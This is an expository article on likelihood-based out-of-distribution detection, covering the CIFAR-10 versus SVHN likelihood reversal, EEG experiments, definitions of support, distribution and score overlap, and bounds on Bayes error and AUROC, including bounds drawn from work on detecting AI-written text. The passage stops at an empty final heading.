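# Support overlap and the limits of likelihood-based out-of-distribution detection

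## Likelihood as an anomaly score, and the result that put it in doubt

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine learning system comes from the same source as the system's training data. The source of the training data is called the in-distribution, P. Any other source whose inputs the detector should flag is called an out-distribution, Q. The detector is usually built using examples from P alone, and it has to classify inputs one at a time, without information about Q.

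A study of electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, shows why such a detector is useful. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a classifier to sort two-second EEG segments into normal and abnormal, using hospital recordings labelled by neurologists. On new recordings from the same source, the classifier was right 80.5% of the time. They then added a copy of each test segment sampled 200 times a second instead of the 100 used in training, a mismatch they describe as surprisingly common in practice. Accuracy over the mixture fell to 67.5%, which implies about 54.5% on the altered copies, barely better than chance. Discarding the classifier's low-confidence predictions raised accuracy only to 69.3%. When a separate detector screened the inputs, accuracy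 on those that remained was 80.7%.

### From a density to a detector

One recipe for the detector goes back to Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, who wanted to know when to trust a neural network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Fit a density model to the training data. For a new input x, compute the negative log-likelihood (NLL),

NLL(x) = −log m(x),

where m is the model's density. Flag x if the NLL exceeds a threshold. Setting the threshold requires no examples from Q: an engineer can score some held-out in-distribution inputs and choose the value that only 5% of them exceed, say. The reasoning is that P seldom produces inputs of low density, so an input of low density probably came from somewhere else. Bishop's test worked. As Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, recount, a model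 of four classes picked out data from a fifth, though they suspect that the success was a coincidence or owed something to the small size of the inputs, which had 16 numbers each.

Fitting normally means choosing the parameters that minimize the average NLL of the training data. With unlimited data, that average equals the entropy of P plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to the model, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two agree. The entropy is fixed, so training can lower the average only by bringing m closer to P. Inputs that P never produces do not enter the average, so the only constraint on the model's density there is that it must integrate to one over all inputs.

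Several families of model can supply m. A normalizing flow is an invertible function f, built from neural networks, that turns an input x into a vector z of the same length, so that the training data come out looking like draws from a standard Gaussian. If g is the Gaussian density, the change-of-variables formula gives the model's density exactly:

log m(x) = log g(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

Here J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x, and the second term corrects for stretching. If f doubles every length on a line, a unit interval of x covers two units of z, so the density at x is twice the Gaussian density at the matching z. Many experiments on this subject use Glow, a flow that Kingma and Dhariwal published in 2018. Newer continuous flows replace the single function with a differential equation that gradually turns noise into data, and they replace the determinant with an integral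 along the path.

An autoregressive model treats the input as a sequence and predicts each value from the values before it:

m(x) = m(x₁) · m(x₂ | x₁) · m(x₃ | x₁, x₂) ⋯

PixelCNN and its successor PixelCNN++ do this for the pixels of an image, and language models do it for text.

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that adds noise to training images step by step until only noise is left. It generates new images by running the learned reversal from fresh noise. Its likelihood is harder to compute, because the usual training objective gives only a bound, and a closer value requires treating the reverse process as a continuous flow. Variational autoencoders, an older family of models that describe each input through a set of hidden variables, also give a bound.

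### Reading the scores

Flows yield densities, while autoregressive models usually yield probabilities. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed one, and it must be integrated over a region to give a probability. It also depends on the units. Dividing all pixel values by 256 multiplies the density by 256 once for every pixel value in the image. Every image gets the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. Digital images also have whole-number intensities, so a continuous model could reach an unlimited density by placing ever narrower spikes on the whole numbers. The standard remedy is to add a little random noise to each value in training. If the noise is uniform over the width of one intensity level, the average log-density of the noisy image is a lower bound on the log-probability of the original, which makes flows and autoregressive models roughly comparable.

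Papers on images mostly report bits per dimension (BPD), which is the NLL in bits divided by the number of input values. A lower BPD means a higher likelihood. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A model that treated all 256 intensity levels as equally likely would score 8 BPD on any image.

A made-up example with five inputs shows how researchers grade a detector. Three in-distribution inputs have NLLs of 2, 3 and 5, and two out-distribution inputs have NLLs of 4 and 6. With the threshold at 3.5, the detector flags the inputs with NLLs of 4, 5 and 6. These include both out-distribution inputs, for a true positive rate of 100%, and one of the three in-distribution inputs, for a false positive rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 5.5 removes the false positive, but the detector then misses the out-distribution input with an NLL of 4.

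The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a random in-distribution input ranks as more normal than a random out-distribution input, with ties counted as half. In the example, five of the six such pairs are in the right order (the insider at 5 and the outsider at 4 are not), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. If the two outsiders scored 1 and 2.5 instead, only one of the six pairs would be in the right order, and the AUROC would drop to 0.17. The score would still separate the two groups fairly well, but in the wrong order.

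### The 2018 result

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this method on modern image models, expecting it to work. They trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and another on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. They then used each model to score test images from its own dataset and from a plainly different one, which was Street View House Numbers (SVHN) for the CIFAR-10 model and the handwritten digits of MNIST for the Fashion-MNIST model.

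| Glow trained on | Average BPD, own test images | Average BPD, foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

In both cases the foreign images had higher likelihoods, by over one bit per dimension. Over 3,072 values, the gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is about 3,300 bits per image, so the model's density is about 2^3,300 times as high on the house numbers (comparing geometric means). The whole histogram of SVHN scores was shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few outliers don't explain the difference in averages. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same ordering with PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, and also when they trained Glow on photographs of celebrities (CelebA) or on ImageNet and tested it on SVHN. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. Images of one constant colour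 had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 BPD under the CIFAR-10 model.

At the end of the same year, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN reversal for PixelCNN++, with an AUROC of 0.158. In its results, the detector would have to falsely flag 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images to catch 95% of the SVHN house numbers.

The AUROC is even lower for Glow. Morningstar and colleagues measured 0.064, which means that a random CIFAR-10 image ranks as more normal than a random SVHN image only about 6% of the time. Reversing the rule to flag inputs whose likelihood is too high would fix this case but fail when the datasets are swapped. Glow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of 0.990 under the ordinary rule, which the reversed rule would turn into 0.010. Someone who does not know Q in advance cannot tell which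 rule to use.

The failure is not universal. The same CIFAR-10 model detected images of random noise perfectly. A variational autoencoder that Morningstar and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST detected MNIST with an AUROC of 0.931, whereas the autoencoder of Nalisnick and colleagues assigned higher likelihood to the digits than to the clothing images. The Fashion-MNIST result therefore depends partly on the model and on how its likelihood is estimated, while the CIFAR-10 and SVHN result has been more robust.

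### The effect in 2026

Better generative models have not solved the problem. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) repeated the original comparison with a continuous flow trained by flow matching, a current method in which a network learns the velocities that carry noise into data. They obtained an AUROC of 0.105 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.980 for the reverse. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) still lists both of the 2018 pairs among five widely recognized failures of likelihood.

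The EEG study suggests that the problem is not limited to images. Bomatter and Gouk also trained a continuous flow on the unaltered recordings and used its likelihood to detect altered ones. The AUROC was 0.143 for segments sampled at 200 measurements per second, which had severely degraded the classifier's performance. Milder versions of the same change gave 0.275 (at 150 per second) and 0.369 (at 125), so the detector did worse as the alteration grew. For segments with everything above 15 cycles per second filtered out, the AUROC was 0.016. Recordings from a second hospital showed the same pattern, with 0.056 for the 200-per-second copies and 0.007 for the filtered ones.

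Both changes make the signal smoother. When Bomatter and Gouk instead recomputed the voltages against a different reference electrode, the likelihood worked well, with AUROCs between 0.927 and 0.950 on the first hospital's data. Their flow gave the highest likelihood to completely flat segments, which closely parallel the constant-colour images of 2018. Likelihood therefore appears to fail on simple or smooth inputs in any medium where they can arise, although two kinds of data are weak evidence for a general law.

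### Two readings

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, distinguish two explanations for such results. The first is that the model is right. House numbers have high likelihood under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, and a perfect model would rank them much as Glow does. Defenders of this view use the difference between density and probability to explain how house numbers could have high likelihood even though nobody expects to find them in CIFAR-10. A standard Gaussian in d dimensions has its highest density at the mean, but for large d nearly all draws land at a distance of about √d from it, because there is far more volume at that distance. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, conjectured that SVHN images occupy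 a similar place in the fitted model, which gives them high density but never generates images like them. Zhang and colleagues point out that later authors took the conjecture to be about the true distribution as well.

The second explanation is that the model is wrong. In that case, the true distribution P gives house numbers little or no density, and the high density Glow assigns them is estimation error, the difference between the fitted model and P.

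The two explanations require different fixes. If the model is wrong, a sufficiently good model would fix the detector, and the 1994 recipe can be kept. If the model is right, better modelling will not help, and the score has to change. The explanation that the model is right also rests on an assumption that its supporters do not always state. For a house number to be likely under the CIFAR-10 distribution, that distribution must be able to produce it, so some images could come from either source.

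## What it means for two distributions to overlap

In the literature on out-of-distribution detection, "overlap" has at least three meanings. It can mean that some inputs could come from either of the distributions P and Q, that P and Q often produce the same inputs, or that a detector gives similar scores to inputs from both. The first two depend only on P and Q, while the third also depends on the detector. Some of the disagreement about likelihood comes from confusing these meanings.

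### Support, distribution and score overlap

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability, or positive density if it is continuous. Zhang and colleagues count P and Q as overlapping in support when

Q(support of P) > 0,

that is, when a draw from Q has some chance of landing where P is positive. Support overlap is a yes-or-no property. A single image that each source produces once in a billion draws is enough for a yes.

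Distribution overlap measures how much the two sources have in common:

overlap(P, Q) = ∫ min(p(x), q(x)) dx

For discrete inputs, a sum replaces the integral. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no mass. This measure is much older than its use in machine learning. *Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples* traces it to Gini and Livada and to Weitzman.

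| Input | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under P | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Probability under Q | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Smaller of the two | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row adds up to 0.3, which is the distribution overlap.

The overlap can also be computed from the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. Here the gap is largest for {A, B}, which has probability 0.8 under P and 0.1 under Q, so the distance is 0.7, or one minus the overlap. This holds in general. Let S be the set of inputs where p is at least as large as q. The smaller density is q inside S and p outside it, so the overlap equals Q(S) + 1 − P(S). Since the gap is largest for S, the overlap is one minus the total variation distance. *The generalized underlap coefficient with an application in clustering* (2026)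 gives the same identity and credits it to Schmid and Schmidt.

A detector reduces each input x to a number s(x), such as its NLL, rather than comparing whole distributions. P and Q each produce a distribution of scores, and the area these two score distributions share is the score overlap, or OVL. Suppose a poor detector gives the score 1 to inputs A and D and the score 2 to B and C. Under P, each score has probability 0.5, and under Q, scores 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The OVL is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, three times the distribution overlap, because the detector gives the same score to A, which only P produces, and D, which only Q produces.

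No score can err in the opposite direction and make P and Q look further apart than they are. Any set of score values corresponds to a set of inputs, namely those that receive one of these scores. The largest gap between P and Q over sets of that kind cannot exceed the largest gap over all sets of inputs. The total variation distance between the score distributions is therefore at most the distance between P and Q, and so

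OVL ≥ overlap(P, Q).

This is the data processing inequality from information theory. The two sides are equal when no input in S has the same score as an input outside S. The likelihood ratio p(x)/q(x) always meets this condition, because S is the set where the ratio is at least one. In the example, the ratios are infinite for A, 3 for B, 2/3 for C and 0 for D, and using them as scores lowers the OVL to 0.3.

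The score overlap of any detector, however good its model, is therefore at least as large as the distribution overlap. The terms are easy to confuse. Montazeran and Köthe (2025) write in *OOD Detection with immature Models* that support overlap increases as a model trains, but they plot the OVL of the model's scores. Training changes the scores but not P, Q, or their supports.

### Three cases

The three measures can give completely different results. Each pair of distributions in this table has overlapping supports, and the last column uses the exact NLL under P as the score.

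| P | Q | Distribution overlap | OVL of the NLL under P |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | N(6, 1) | 0.0027 | 0.0038 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | Uniform on [0.8, 1.8] | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Standard Gaussian in the plane | The same Gaussian moved onto the diagonal | 0 | 1 |

The normal distributions P = N(0, 1) and Q = N(6, 1) both have positive density on the whole line, so their supports are identical. Their densities cross at 3, halfway between the means, and each distribution has a probability of only 0.00135 of falling on the other's side. These two tails make up the whole overlap. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) gives the overlap of two normal distributions with a common standard deviation σ as 2Φ(−|difference of means| / (2σ)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Here that is 2Φ(−3), or about 0.0027, which is also the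 smallest possible sum of a detector's two error rates. The NLL under P does slightly worse than this minimum because it depends only on x². It gives the same score to 3.5, which is much more probable under Q, and −3.5, which almost certainly came from P.

The uniform distributions share less of their support than the bell curves, whose supports coincide entirely, but they share far more mass. An input below 0.8 can only have come from P, and one above 1 can only have come from Q. A fifth of the draws from each distribution land between 0.8 and 1, where both densities equal one and the source cannot be determined from the input. This overlap is about 74 times that of the bell curves. The amount of input space two supports share is therefore a poor guide to how hard the sources are to tell apart. The NLL reaches the floor in this case because it is zero on [0, 1] and infinite elsewhere, and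 no other information about the input would help.

The diagonal case comes from Zhang and colleagues, who use it to show that a likelihood score can fail. P is a standard Gaussian in the plane. A sample from Q is a point drawn from P and moved to a point (z, z) on the diagonal at the same distance from the origin. Since P has positive density everywhere in the plane, its support contains all of Q's, and Q(support of P) equals 1. By the definition of support overlap, the two could hardly overlap more. Yet a detector that checks whether the two coordinates are equal separates them perfectly, because every draw from Q passes and a draw from P passes with probability zero, since a line has no area.

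The density of P, however, cannot distinguish P from Q here, because it depends only on the distance from the origin, which the construction preserves. The NLL therefore has exactly the same distribution under P and Q, so the OVL of the NLL is 1, although the overlap of P and Q themselves is 0.

In this example, Q has no density in the ordinary sense, because all its probability lies on the diagonal, which has zero area. We can still apply the overlap formula by defining the densities p and q relative to the average of the two distributions, (P + Q)/2. Then p is zero on the diagonal and q is zero off it, so the smaller of the two is zero everywhere.

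### When some error is unavoidable

Zhang and colleagues state as a proposition that if Q gives positive probability to the support of P, any test has a nonzero probability of error. Their own diagonal example contradicts this. The proof requires a perfect test to accept every point in the support of P, but a perfect test can reject points in the support that together have probability zero under P, such as those on the diagonal. The proposition is correct when P and Q both have ordinary densities or are both discrete, which are the settings where people usually invoke it.

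The exact condition uses a notion from measure theory. Two distributions are mutually singular if there is a set A with

P(A) = 1 and Q(A) = 0.

A detector that accepts the inputs in A and flags all others errs with probability zero. Conversely, the inputs that a perfect detector accepts form such a set. So some error is unavoidable exactly when P and Q are not mutually singular, that is, when their distribution overlap is greater than zero.

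Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, build this condition into their definition. They take the densities of P and Q with respect to a common measure and say that the distributions overlap if both densities are positive on a set of positive measure. The diagonal case does not count as overlap in this sense, but it doesn't belong to what they call the separate space either, since that requires the supports to have no point in common. Even the uniform distributions on [0, 1] and [1, 2] fall between the two categories if supports are defined, as usual, to include their boundaries, because both supports then contain the point 1, which each distribution produces with probability zero.

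Even when a perfect test exists, examples of P alone may not be enough to find it. Someone who has seen only draws from the planar Gaussian has no reason to check whether the two coordinates are equal rather than, say, whether the first is twice the second.

Mutual singularity can also disappear with a little noise. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 blurs the points on the diagonal sideways, Q acquires an ordinary density and the distribution overlap rises from zero to about 2.5%. Physical measurements nearly always contain some noise of this kind, so exact singularity is more often a feature of the mathematical description than of the recorded data. It could still be a fair approximation for images if they lie close to low-dimensional surfaces, as some explanations of the 2018 result assume.

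For digital images, support overlap always makes some error unavoidable. There are finitely many possible images, so every image in a distribution's support has positive probability, and a single image in both supports makes the distribution overlap positive. That overlap can still be extremely small. Suppose P chooses every pixel of a 32-by-32 greyscale image uniformly at random from 256 levels, while Q does the same for the left half and copies its mirror image into the right half. P produces a symmetric image with probability 256^−512, or about 10^−1233, and this is the distribution overlap. A detector that checks for symmetry misclassifies only these images from P, so its errors are too rare to observe in practice. The NLL under P again cannot distinguish P from Q, because P gives every image the same probability.

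### The support of the model

So far, P has referred to the true data distribution. A fitted model has its own support, which for most models in this field is the entire input space, regardless of the training data.

A normalizing flow assigns positive density to every input x. By the change-of-variables formula, this density is the Gaussian density at the point x maps to, multiplied by the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant. The Gaussian density is positive everywhere, and the determinant is never zero because a flow is smooth in both directions (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024, *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*). Changing the network's weights changes how large the model's density at x is but cannot make it zero.

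Autoregressive models reach the same result by another route. PixelCNN predicts each intensity with a softmax, which turns 256 numbers a₀, …, a₂₅₅ into probabilities:

probability of level k = exp(a_k) / (exp(a₀) + ⋯ + exp(a₂₅₅))

An exponential is always positive, so no intensity level gets probability zero. PixelCNN++ instead spreads a mixture of logistic curves over the intensity scale and gives each level the area under the mixture curve over its own interval. These areas are also positive, because the tails of a logistic curve never reach zero. The probability of an image is the product of 3,072 such factors, so it is positive too. A computer may round an extremely small probability to zero, but the probability defined by the model is still positive.

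Maximum likelihood training also encourages a model to spread probability beyond the data. A single training image with probability zero would make the average NLL infinite, so the model has to cover all the training data. No comparable penalty stops it from placing probability where data never occur, and Zhang and colleagues note that with limited data this favours models that are too spread out. For example, a Gaussian fitted to a large sample from the uniform distribution on [0, 1] has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.289. It places about 8% of its probability outside the interval, and its density at 1.2 is 0.07, although the uniform distribution can never produce that value.

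Positive model density on an image is not evidence that the data distribution could produce it. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues treat a pretrained Glow model as the true P and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, as Q. They argue that the supports overlap because Glow assigns positive density to all the CelebA images. This inference is valid under their definition because they stipulate that Glow is the in-distribution, but it would be equally valid for any other images, including random noise. With an ordinary model of CIFAR-10, the same observation would not show whether the process that produced CIFAR-10 could ever produce a celebrity portrait.

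### What dequantization does

Stored images have whole-number intensities, which raises a further complication for flows. A 32-by-32 colour image is one of 256^3,072 points on a grid. Because the grid has finitely many points, it has no volume, so a flow gives it a probability of zero even though the flow's density is positive at each point. The raw image distribution and any flow fitted to it are therefore mutually singular, and someone could tell real images from the flow's unrounded samples by checking whether the intensities are whole numbers.

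The random noise added in training, a step called dequantization, removes this mismatch. With uniform noise between 0 and 1, an image's probability spreads evenly over a cube with sides of length one, with the image at one corner. The density everywhere in the cube equals the probability of the original image. Cubes that belong to different images do not intersect, and rounding down recovers the original. If P and Q both receive this noise, the distribution overlap stays at

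Σ min(P(x), Q(x)),

summed over all possible images x, exactly as before. Uniform dequantization neither creates overlap nor removes it.

Gaussian noise behaves differently because it is unbounded. It gives both distributions positive density everywhere, so any two image sources overlap in support, even if they had no image in common. Their distribution overlap can still be negligible. Suppose P always produces one image and Q always produces another that is one level brighter in each of the 3,072 values, a difference a viewer would hardly notice. After Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half a level is added, their distribution overlap is 2Φ(−√3,072), or about 10^−669. For a single pixel value, the same noise would give an overlap of 0.32. Small differences add up over many dimensions, which is one reason why full support and near-perfect separability so often occur together in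 images.

### What a finite sample can show

No finite sample is enough to determine the true support, so the data can't make up for a model whose support is uninformative. Suppose P never produces house numbers, and let P′ draw from SVHN with probability δ and from P otherwise. Only P′ overlaps with SVHN in support. The chance that n draws from P′ include no house number is (1 − δ)^n. For 50,000 draws, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and a δ of one in a million, that chance is about 95%. In those cases the sample is distributed exactly as one from P, and no statistical method can tell which source produced it.

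If 50,000 independent draws include no house number, δ is below about 0.006% with 95% confidence. A larger sample would lower this limit but not to zero, and support overlap depends on whether δ is exactly zero.

A single image drawn from both P and Q would prove that their supports overlap. But when the number of possible images is large, failing to find a shared image is very weak evidence that the supports don't overlap. If P and Q were the same uniform distribution over 2^1,000 images, two samples of 50,000 would almost certainly share no images.

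Researchers therefore have to assume an answer rather than measure it, and their assumptions differ. Zhang and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports, but acknowledge that this is untestable. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, assume that the true data density is positive at every point of the input space, so its support overlaps with that of any other distribution on that space.

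Distribution overlap is less sensitive than support to small changes in a distribution. Replacing P with P′ changes the answer about support from no to yes, but it changes the distribution overlap with SVHN by at most δ, which is one part in a million in the example. Distribution overlap also determines how many errors a detector must make. It is still difficult to estimate from samples. Fu and colleagues report that estimates based on smoothing the data depend heavily on how much smoothing is used and fail in high dimensions, while the formula for normal curves can be inaccurate for other shapes.

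An upper bound on the distribution overlap is easier to obtain, because the OVL of any score is at least as large as that overlap. If a classifier trained on examples of both sources gives them well-separated scores on new data, the sources must share little mass. Matching scores, however, don't show that the distributions overlap. On the diagonal, for example, the NLL has an OVL of 1 even though the distributions share no mass.

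## How much overlap costs the best possible detector

Zhang and colleagues argue against the view that house numbers really are likely under the CIFAR-10 distribution. Part of their case is Proposition 2, that overlapping supports make some error unavoidable. How much this proposition should count depends on the size of the error, which it does not specify.

### The smallest possible error

Suppose P and Q are not mutually singular, and let p and q be their densities, or their probabilities if the inputs are discrete. A test accepts the inputs in some set A and flags the rest. Its false positive rate is the integral of p over the flagged inputs. Its miss rate, the share of inputs from Q that it accepts, is the integral of q over A.

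At every input, p and q are both at least as large as min(p, q). Putting the minimum in place of p in one integral and in place of q in the other can therefore only lower their sum. The two integrals then cover all inputs between them, so

false positive rate + miss rate ≥ ∫ min(p(x), q(x)) dx = overlap(P, Q).

The right-hand side is positive because P and Q are not mutually singular, so at least one of the two error rates is positive. This proves the proposition. If P and Q have ordinary densities, support overlap is enough to rule out mutual singularity. When Q gives positive probability to the support of P, both densities are positive on a region with positive volume, so their minimum has a positive integral there.

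The proof doesn't depend on how the test chooses A, so it applies even to someone who knows P and Q exactly and has unlimited computing power. Tossing a coin on doubtful inputs doesn't help either, because the coin splits p and q in the same proportion, and each part is still at least the corresponding share of the minimum of p and q.

The smallest possible sum of a detector's two error rates equals the overlap between the distributions, and the test that accepts x whenever p(x) ≥ q(x) achieves this minimum. Statisticians call this result Le Cam's lemma. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) proves it in terms of the total variation distance D, which is one minus the overlap.

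The lemma constrains only the sum of the two error rates. With P uniform on [0, 1] and Q uniform on [0.8, 1.8], a test that accepts all of [0, 1] has no false positives and misses 20% of the inputs from Q. A test that accepts only inputs below 0.8 misses no inputs from Q but flags 20% of the inputs from P. Moving the cut between 0.8 and 1 lowers one error rate by as much as it raises the other.

### When the two sources are not equally common

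The Bayes error is the smallest share of wrong decisions that any rule can achieve when inputs from the two sources arrive in known proportions. If half come from each, it is half the sum of the two error rates, and therefore half the overlap. This is 0.1 for the uniform distributions and 0.00135 for N(0, 1) and N(6, 1).

Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity*, give the formula for other proportions. If a share π of all inputs comes from Q, the Bayes error is

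∫ min((1 − π) p(x), π q(x)) dx.

When inputs from Q are rare, the Bayes error can be small even if the best detector catches almost none of them. Suppose that 1% of inputs come from Q. In the uniform case, the Bayes error drops to 0.002, and the best rule accepts everything in [0, 1], including a fifth of the inputs from Q. If P is N(0, 1) and Q is N(0.5, 1), the best rule flags only inputs above about 9.4, where q is more than 99 times as large as p. Inputs that large almost never occur, so the error is about 1%, the same as with no detector.

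People install detectors because a missed outsider is worse than a false alarm. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) extends the formula to unequally weighted errors by multiplying each proportion by the weight of the corresponding error. If a miss is weighted 99 times as heavily as a false alarm, the weights cancel the effect of the outsiders' 1% share, and the best rule again compares p with q directly.

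Overlap also makes the best decision depend on the proportion of inputs that come from Q, which can't be estimated from examples of P. In the uniform case, the best rule accepts inputs between 0.8 and 1 if fewer than half of all inputs come from Q, and flags them if more than half do (counting both errors equally). Someone who trains a detector on P alone has to choose one rule, which will be wrong for some proportions however much training data there is. Without overlap, one rule makes no errors at any proportion. Fang and colleagues prove more generally that if P and Q overlap, and the rules available to the learner include some with almost no error on P and others with almost no error on Q, then no learning algorithm is guaranteed to approach the best achievable error at every proportion.

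### A ceiling on the AUROC

The AUROC does not depend on proportions, so it needs its own bound. At any threshold, the true and false positive rates are the probabilities that Q and P give to the same set of flagged inputs, so they differ by at most D. Hence

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + D,

and the true positive rate cannot exceed 1 either.

The ROC curve lies in a square with an area of 1. The inequality keeps it out of the upper left corner, a right triangle whose corners are (0, D), (0, 1) and (1 − D, 1). Both legs of the triangle have length 1 − D, which is the overlap, so its area is half the square of the overlap. What remains is the ceiling:

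AUROC ≤ 1 − overlap²/2 = 1/2 + D − D²/2.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues published this bound in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), a study of whether software can tell machine-written text from human writing. They proved the theorem with text in mind, but it holds for any two distributions.

P and Q can each be divided into a common part, which makes up a fraction of each equal to the overlap, and a remainder. The square of the overlap is the probability that a random insider and a random outsider both come from the common part. When they do, they are two draws from the same distribution, so any score ranks them correctly exactly half the time, counting ties as half. Even if a score ranks every other pair correctly, it therefore ranks only 1 − overlap²/2 of all pairs correctly.

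Some pairs of distributions reach the ceiling. For any P whose support excludes some inputs, Sadasivan and colleagues construct a Q that puts probability D outside P's support, matches P on the least dense part of the support, and avoids the densest part. For this Q, the NLL under P is the best possible score. So the 1994 recipe can be optimal even when the supports overlap, provided the overlap lies where P has low density.

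Chakraborty and colleagues go further and treat the ceiling as the AUROC of the best detector for every pair of distributions. That is a mistake. Their proof shows that the best test meets the limit on the ROC curve at one threshold, where p equals q, but the AUROC depends on the whole curve. For N(0, 1) and N(0.5, 1), the ceiling is 0.678 and the best achievable AUROC is 0.638. The one point does guarantee something, however. Joining it to the two ends of the curve by straight lines gives an area of (1 + D)/2, so the best AUROC always lies between

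(1 + D)/2 and 1/2 + D − D²/2.

The two ends of this range are never more than 1/8 apart, so the distribution overlap nearly determines how well the best detector can do.

### Worked examples

With the uniform distributions, D is 0.8 and the ceiling is 0.98. The likelihood ratio, which is the best score for any given pair of distributions, reaches this ceiling. It ranks inputs below 0.8 as the most normal, inputs above 1 as the least normal, and those in between as equal. It produces ties only when both inputs fall between 0.8 and 1, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the AUROC loses half of that. The NLL under P reaches only 0.90, the bottom of the range, because it gives the same score to inputs that only P produces and inputs that both distributions produce. If P were very slightly less dense between 0.8 and 1 than below 0.8, the NLL would rank these two groups correctly and its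 AUROC would jump to about 0.98.

For N(0, 1) and N(m, 1) with positive m, the ratio q(x)/p(x) equals exp(mx − m²/2), which rises with x. The best score is therefore x itself. If X comes from P and Y from Q, then Y − X is normal with mean m and variance 2, so Y exceeds X with probability

Φ(m/√2).

| m | Distribution overlap | Bayes error, equal shares | Ceiling on AUROC | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
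| 0.5 | 0.803 | 0.401 | 0.678 | 0.638 |
| 1 | 0.617 | 0.309 | 0.810 | 0.760 |
| 2 | 0.317 | 0.159 | 0.950 | 0.921 |
| 3 | 0.134 | 0.067 | 0.991 | 0.983 |
| 6 | 0.0027 | 0.00135 | 0.999996 | 0.99999 |

Support overlap alone rules out only perfect detection. The supports are identical in every row, yet the best AUROC ranges from not much better than guessing to a value that no ordinary experiment could distinguish from 1.

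This weakens Proposition 2 as an objection to the view that the model is right. Defenders of that view can assume that the probability of CIFAR-10 producing a house number is as small as they like. The unavoidable error would then be too rare to notice, so near-perfect detection would not be evidence against their view.

The ceiling also implies that if a detector has an AUROC of a, the overlap is at most √(2(1 − a)). In tests by Morningstar and colleagues, Glow trained on SVHN separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.990, so the two sources share at most about 14% of their mass (ignoring sampling error). Overlap is symmetric, so the same limit applies when CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution, and some detector can reach at least 0.990 there too. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 reached only 0.064 on this pair, but not because the two kinds of image are hard to tell apart.

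A high AUROC does not guarantee good performance at the threshold someone needs. Sadasivan and colleagues give the example of a plagiarism checker that should catch more than 90% of machine-written essays while falsely accusing fewer than 1% of students. The limit on the ROC curve makes this impossible unless D exceeds 0.89, so an overlap of 11% is too much, even though it allows an AUROC of up to 0.994. For the uniform pair, the best AUROC is 0.98, but no detector can catch more than 81% of the outsiders at a false positive rate of 1%.

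### What "best possible" leaves out

All these limits describe an ideal detector that knows both distributions. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that designers of text detectors can query AI systems and study the output, which gives them examples of the other source. In out-of-distribution detection, Q is unknown, so a real detector may perform much worse than these limits allow, even with a perfect model of P.

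A language model usually chooses its words with a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long sequence of seemingly random numbers. With a given prompt and a 64-bit seed, it can produce at most 2^64 different texts. A person is extremely unlikely to write any of them, so the overlap between the two sources is almost zero and the ceiling is almost 1. Sadasivan and colleagues address this objection to their result. They accept that a near-perfect detector exists in theory but argue that nobody could run it in a reasonable time, so they replace D with the largest gap that an efficient test can find. With a good generator, this gap is at most negligibly larger than the distance under true randomness, so the ceiling for efficient detectors returns to roughly its value under true randomness.

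The overlap of two distributions can be hard to compute even when both are fully known. Bhattacharyya and colleagues study Bayes nets, which describe a distribution by listing how each variable depends on a few others. They prove that when each variable may depend on two others, deciding whether the overlap is zero is NP-complete, so no known method is efficient in all cases. For discrete variables, the overlap is zero exactly when the supports have no point in common. If all the variables are independent, their algorithm can efficiently approximate the overlap to any desired accuracy.

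### Several inputs from one source

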